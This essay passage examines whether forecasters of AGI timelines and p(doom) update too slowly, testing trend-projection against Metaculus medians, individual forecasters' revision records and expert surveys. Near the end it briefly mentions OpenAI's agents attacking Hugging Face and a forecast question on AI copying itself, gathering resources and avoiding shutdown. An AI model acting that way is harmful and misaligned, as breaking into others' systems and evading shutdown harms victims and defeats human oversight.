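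### A correction factor of one's own

Ruth is at 10%, and her last revision was five points. If she is as slow as the average inflation forecast, she should add 1.2 times that and go to 16%. If she is like the busiest Metaculus questions, she should add half a point. If she overreacts, as most individuals in the tournament and the inflation surveys seem to, she should come down slightly. None of these results deserves much trust, because nobody measured the ratios on credences about AI and one of them describes changes over a single day. It isn't even clear whether she should go up or down, but all three results are far below the 64% that her friend got by projecting her odds.

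Her own record would be a better guide than anyone's average, since the tournament showed that excess movement is a fairly stable habit. She could run the movement test on the same short-term AI questions she could use to check her calibration, if she wrote down a credence for each one every week. Augenblick and Rabin suggest collecting enough questions for the starting uncertainties to add up to at least 3. A question that starts at 20% contributes 0.16, so she'd need about nineteen of them, preferably unrelated.

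If her movement were half what it should be, she would have good reason to react more strongly to news on questions like those. But these studies give her more reasons not to apply that correction to p(doom). The card experiment suggests that she may underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence, and questions that close within a year tend to produce strong evidence. The markets moved too much when the answer was furthest away, and an answer due by 2100 is further away than any in the data. Practice also reduced people's errors, but she can't practice predicting a catastrophe that would happen only once.

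She also cannot collect a separate record for questions like p(doom). A question that starts at 2% contributes only about 0.02 to the total, so she would need around 150 such questions about unrelated catastrophes, and she would have to survive any that happened in order to score her forecasts.

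## What the records of AI forecasters show

You can test the trend argument on a forecaster's record by checking, after each revision, whether her next forecast is closer to a repeat of that revision or to no change. If she has just moved from 2050 to 2040, a repeat would put her next forecast at 2030, while no change would leave it at 2040. The repeat is closer only when her next revision goes in the same direction and is more than half as large as the last.

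The rule is crude, because a careful person would expect each step to be smaller than the last, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how much smaller. Checking it against the records shows only whether you could have predicted a forecaster's next opinion, and a rule that predicts this well could still lead her away from the truth. Nearly all the long public records are also of timelines, which can change a lot while a person's p(doom) stays the same.

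### The crowd on Metaculus

In 2023 a LessWrong user fitted a straight line to Metaculus forecasts, made since the start of 2022, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) would arrive. The forecast date was moving 16 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would match the current date on Halloween 2023, which implied that AGI would arrive that day.

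A line with that slope would have put the median at about 2053 in January 2022 and at mid-2028 in July 2023. But the median in July 2023 was October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted that month. By February 2025 the median was July 2032. Somebody who had kept the July 2023 median as their estimate would have been about nine months off from the new one, while the line would have given a date already in the past.

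Other readers in the thread interpreted the same data differently. One saw an upside-down V, with the forecasts drifting later through 2021 and then dropping sharply. Another saw a single steep fall in early 2022 and little trend afterwards, which would leave no trend to project. One of them remarked that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance.

Metaculus has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. The general system has to pass harder tests, including robotics and questions from a judge trying to expose it as a machine. These medians come from The Decoder, from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and related pages, and from a copy on the Longterm Wiki.

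| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

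Between early 2020 and July 2023, the crowd's median date for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier. Another revision of that size would have put it in 2001. Over the whole series, assuming no change came closer to the next median than repeating the last revision did four times out of five. For general AI, repeating the last revision came closer two times out of three. The forecasts are irregularly spaced and many of the same people answer both questions, so these scores don't mean much individually. But projecting the crowd's last move would not have reliably improved a forecast, and anyone who projected the lengthening of timelines before autumn 2026 would have been wrong when it reversed.

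Only one of these median dates has passed so far. In July 2023 the crowd gave a 50% chance of a weakly general system by January 2026, and in autumn 2026 the question was still open. That doesn't make the forecast bad, since it left a 50% chance of a later date. But someone who had decided in 2023 that the crowd was updating too slowly, and so predicted an even earlier date, would have done worse.

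The passing of time alone explains some of the lengthening. In July 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of a weakly general system by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Suppose that over the next year the forecasters learned only that no such system had appeared. If you spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it falls before 26 July 2026, and they would have ruled that part out. Half of the remaining 64% falls between then and the end of June 2029, so their new median should have been the end of June 2029.

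Their actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, ten months sooner. The median had moved nearly 16 months later in a year, but the forecasters had probably seen some evidence for earlier arrival, or some of them hadn't come back to update. Medians can therefore drift later even when new evidence favors an earlier arrival.

### Kokotajlo's revisions

A crowd's median forecast can move because different people take part, so it helps to follow individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has one of the longest records. In the table, a year without a month means the middle of that year. I leave out periods when he hadn't just revised his forecast, because the two rules agree then.

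| Latest revision | Same again gives | Next forecast | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2070 to 2050 (early 2020) | 2030 | 2030 (November 2020) | Same again |
| 2050 to 2030 (November 2020) | 2010 | 2029 (August 2021) | Staying put |
| 2030 to 2029 (August 2021) | 2028 | 2029 (early 2022) | Staying put |
| 2029 to 2027 (December 2022) | 2025 | 2027 (November 2023) | Staying put |
| 2027 to 2028 (February 2025) | 2029 | 2028 (April 2025) | Staying put |
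| 2028 to end of 2029 (August 2025) | Mid-2031 | 2030 (November 2025) | Staying put |
| End of 2029 to 2030 (November 2025) | End of 2030 | December 2030 (January 2026) | Same again |
| 2030 to December 2030 (January 2026) | Mid-2031 | About mid-2029 (April 2026) | Staying put |
| December 2030 to mid-2029 (April 2026) | End of 2027 | Slightly earlier than in April (August 2026) | Staying put |

Staying put did better than projecting the trend in seven cases and worse in two, but the first row is the trend argument's most striking success in these records. In early 2020 Kokotajlo had just moved his AGI estimate from 2070 to 2050. Had he followed Leahy's advice and projected the same shift again, he would have said 2030, which was his estimate by November. Projecting again in November would have given 2010, a date ten years earlier.

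The success is also less certain than it looks, because the first two medians were reconstructed later. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. He and his colleague Eli Lifland later guessed that these meant medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050. Projecting the probabilities instead gives a median of 2040, which is closer to the 2030 forecast than staying at 2050 would have been, but still ten years off. The 2030 forecast was also for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of the drop may come from forecasting a different event. His November 2023 figure was for a third milestone, when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

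The revision of April 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what a forecaster has learned. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One reason for the change was that time horizons, the length of tasks AI could complete, seemed to be doubling every 4 months. He had thought they were doubling every 5.5. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

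*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), a LessWrong post, attributes about half of the 18 months to that second change. This is consistent with a quick calculation, since cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or almost nine months at the old rate of 5.5 months per doubling. The post also criticizes the word "impressed" as unclear to readers, and notes that the requirement had earlier been raised from six months to three years. Someone projecting Kokotajlo's trend would have to assume that he would keep lowering a requirement he had recently raised.

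The AI Futures Project again changed the question it was forecasting in August 2026, when its timelines also got slightly shorter. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down, AGI could arrive well after the forecast date even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

### Lifland, Cotra and Greenblatt

Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then, in April 2025, 2031. This looks much more like the sluggish updater in the trend argument. He said in July 2022 that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks. Assuming that each revision would be the same size as the last would have predicted his 2038 median to within two years and his 2032 median exactly.

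Lifland's steady run of revisions ended just when it looked most convincing. He moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, partly because he had corrected mistakes in his forecasting model, and to 2035 in November. In April 2026 he moved it about 18 months earlier. Over his whole record, assuming his forecast would stay put beats assuming it would repeat its last change by five to three. He attributed his mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. If those people had been reading the same evidence as he had, some of his steady run came from counting that evidence twice, and projecting the run forward would have made the error bigger.

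Ajeya Cotra's record supports the trend argument better. Her 2020 report had a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A second shift of the same size would have moved her median to 2030. By spring 2026, according to Redwood Research, her median was early 2030 for AI that matches the whole human workforce in AI research. This milestone is different but related, because by 2022 she had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world.

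Cotra also wrote in 2022 that she had an incentive to update too slowly, because a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement. But she saw pressure to move faster too, since most of her friends believed in short timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that her own were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though most people in the world would probably have said they were too short.

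A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, quotes Cotra as saying that her revision came largely from thinking and talking to people, and less from events. The commenter finds it a little suspicious that she and Carlsmith both moved the way opinion around them was moving. I think her account fits two explanations. If Cotra changed her mind without much news, the evidence for 2040 was probably available when she said 2050, as the trend argument assumes. It's also possible that the conversations themselves swayed her, and that she might have moved the other way with different friends.

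Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives probabilities for a fixed date, so conservation of expected evidence applies directly. At the start of 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that he had cut this to about 15% because very fast progress in 2025, which he had thought quite plausible, hadn't happened. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model.

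Another drop of the same size would have put the forecaster at 5%. By March 2026, after several models in a row had beaten his expectations, he was at about 26% for the same milestone and date, roughly where he had started. Someone who had moved all the way to 5% in 2025 would have been 21 points below his March 2026 estimate, and someone who had stayed at 15% would have been 11 points below it.

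Greenblatt says his numbers are unstable on reflection. While commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his figures. Some of the movement in a record like his is therefore noise. But he had always assumed that AI progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research, so when he concluded that AI was further along, he avoided the easy mistake of counting the speed-up as a separate reason for shorter timelines.

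### When everybody moves together

One forecaster collected dated AGI forecasts from people who had made at least two, and charted how each person's forecasts changed. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, nearly all moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who revised their forecast moved it earlier again.

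The chart is rough because its maker treated several definitions of AGI as equivalent, rounded the dates of the forecasts to four points in time, and had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges. The two changes in direction are still clear enough. Projecting the trend forward at the end of 2024 would have been wrong about 2025 for most of these forecasters, and doing so at the end of 2025 would have been wrong about early 2026 for everyone who revised.

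The chart's maker drew the opposite lesson and saw a reason to update immediately. The maker wrote that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict their next update, but had a feeling for which way the next revision would go after seeing how others had moved. Updating immediately could be right if other people's revisions carry information that the maker lacks. But these forecasters try the same models, look at the same graphs and talk to one another, so ten of them moving their forecasts to earlier dates in the same three months is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

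Even forecasters who try to avoid favouring their existing views find it hard. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three estimates were surprisingly close, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But he had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when choosing one of the inputs, and the project says its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

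The third of those methods is a good example of better extrapolation. Kokotajlo thinks AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. He subtracts 1 from each, because a factor of 1 means no help, and assumes the remainder doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

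This might be badly wrong, since the starting figure is little better than a guess (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04). But he is projecting a trend in AI, and other people can dispute each of the numbers. Projecting from the dates 2070, 2050 and 2030 involves no claim about AI that anyone could check.

### Forecasts that have met reality

Actual results are a fairer test of whether forecasters update too slowly than later opinions are, and the trend argument is much stronger on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert whose forecasts are consistently too low can improve the next one by adding the usual shortfall, without learning anything new about AI.

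The institute's panel has also raised its forecasts of AI's impact. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, its June 2026 report, compares the same people's answers in the first and eighth waves of the survey, so the change can't come from new members. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth.

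A rise like that could be correct updating. Since the forecasts are still too low, though, it suggests that people are moving in the right direction but not far enough. I think this is the best evidence of sluggish updating in the AI records, and it applies to a large group of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050.

The surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace runs with AI Impacts show something similar. In 2016, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey the date was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047. One year is unlikely to have brought thirteen times as much evidence as the previous six, so many researchers had probably been slow to take in what they already knew. However, different people answered each time, and the wording greatly affected the answers. When Grace and her colleagues asked about the automation of all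 occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 2023 date was 2116.

Cotra's record is useful because she scores herself in public. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that this task length would be under 40 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she said that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February and that she now expected more than 100 by December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that AI may also have overtaken her prediction about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, though this was less clear than she had first thought.

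Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. If she had corrected for the benchmark errors by expecting less progress in 2026, her predictions for that year would have been even further off.

People with short timelines have tended to err in the other direction, expecting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which is a good result for such a specific scenario. Greenblatt also expected more progress in 2025 than there was. So a correction that helps the median expert would make some of the best-known worriers less accurate. Before projecting where her estimate will go, a person needs to know which group's mistakes she has been making.

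It's also unclear how far a correction to forecasts of benchmark progress should move a forecast date for AGI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between neat tasks and messy real work one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. According to a rule of thumb he reports from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, a model that succeeds at half of the tasks of a given length solves about a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. An expert could have badly underestimated progress on the first third and still be right that the last third will take decades.

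### Shorter timelines and p(doom)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 10% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe soon after arriving. Her p(doom) by 2100 is then 9%. If she moves her median date for AGI from 2050 to 2035, her probability of AGI by 2100 might rise to 97%, which would raise her p(doom) only to 9.7%. But the same shift might double her probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% to 60%, which would double her p(doom) by 2040 from 3% to 6%.

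She might also raise the 10% because she thinks a short timeline leaves less time to make AI safe. That would be a separate judgement, and she'd have to say how much difference the lost years make.

The researchers in Grace's surveys seem to have treated timing and risk as separate questions. Their 50% date came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but the median probability they gave to an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both years. On Metaculus in autumn 2026, forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This is a poor guide to what they believe, since no forecaster would be alive to be scored if the answer were yes, but it shows that a crowd can expect AGI within about four years and still give a low estimate of extinction.

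None of the timeline records above can therefore tell Ruth where her 2%, 5% and 10% are heading.

### Did the expected evidence change anyone's mind?

The anticipation argument is harder to test, because forecasters rarely write down what they would believe after each possible event. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get 22 people to do this. They disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, with a median estimate of 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

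The project found surprisingly little that would bring the two groups closer together. Neither moved much towards the other while it ran, and one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. By the 1/x rule, someone whose estimate is 0.12% can consistently give at most a 0.6% chance that it will ever reach 20%, so the sceptics were at least consistent in not expecting to be persuaded. The usual form of the anticipation argument doesn't apply to them, because they don't expect to be frightened later.

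One of the main questions was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly resembles this, but breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that a system could survive on its own. Somebody would have to ask the same 22 people again to learn whether the attack changed the sceptics' views as much as they had said such evidence would.

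Cotra's 2026 forecasts come closer to a test, though they concern timelines rather than doom. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Some other forecasters, including a few she considers more bullish than herself, told her that seemed a bit high. Her forecast for time horizons then roughly quadrupled in under two months, but she still said 10% was about right. An outsider can't tell whether that was consistent, because she hadn't published the probability she would give if time horizons grew that fast. If it would have been 30%, staying at 10% would need explaining. But AI's ability to do longer coding tasks shouldn't have changed her estimate much if she thought research judgement was the real obstacle.

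The swings in opinion in 2025 and 2026 give the anticipation argument some support. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later wrote that they were shaking his profession like an earthquake. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why timelines were getting longer, and opinion reversed just as he finished his research. He asks what people could have learned so quickly that they "didn't know already on some level".

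Wiblin's preferred measure of progress is an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 benchmarks. Its growth sped up in late 2024 and then stayed fairly steady through the gloom about GPT-5 and the excitement that followed. GPT-5 was on the existing trend, though much of the public saw it as a flop. Someone who had written down in early 2025 what steady progress would look like by December would have had less reason to lengthen their timeline in the autumn or shorten it again at Christmas.

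She would have been wrong to ignore the winter's news completely. Agents had become reliable enough for programmers to hand them whole projects, and a benchmark index doesn't directly measure that reliability. Greenblatt could at least point to a written prediction he had got wrong, while most people who changed their minds that winter had probably never written one down.
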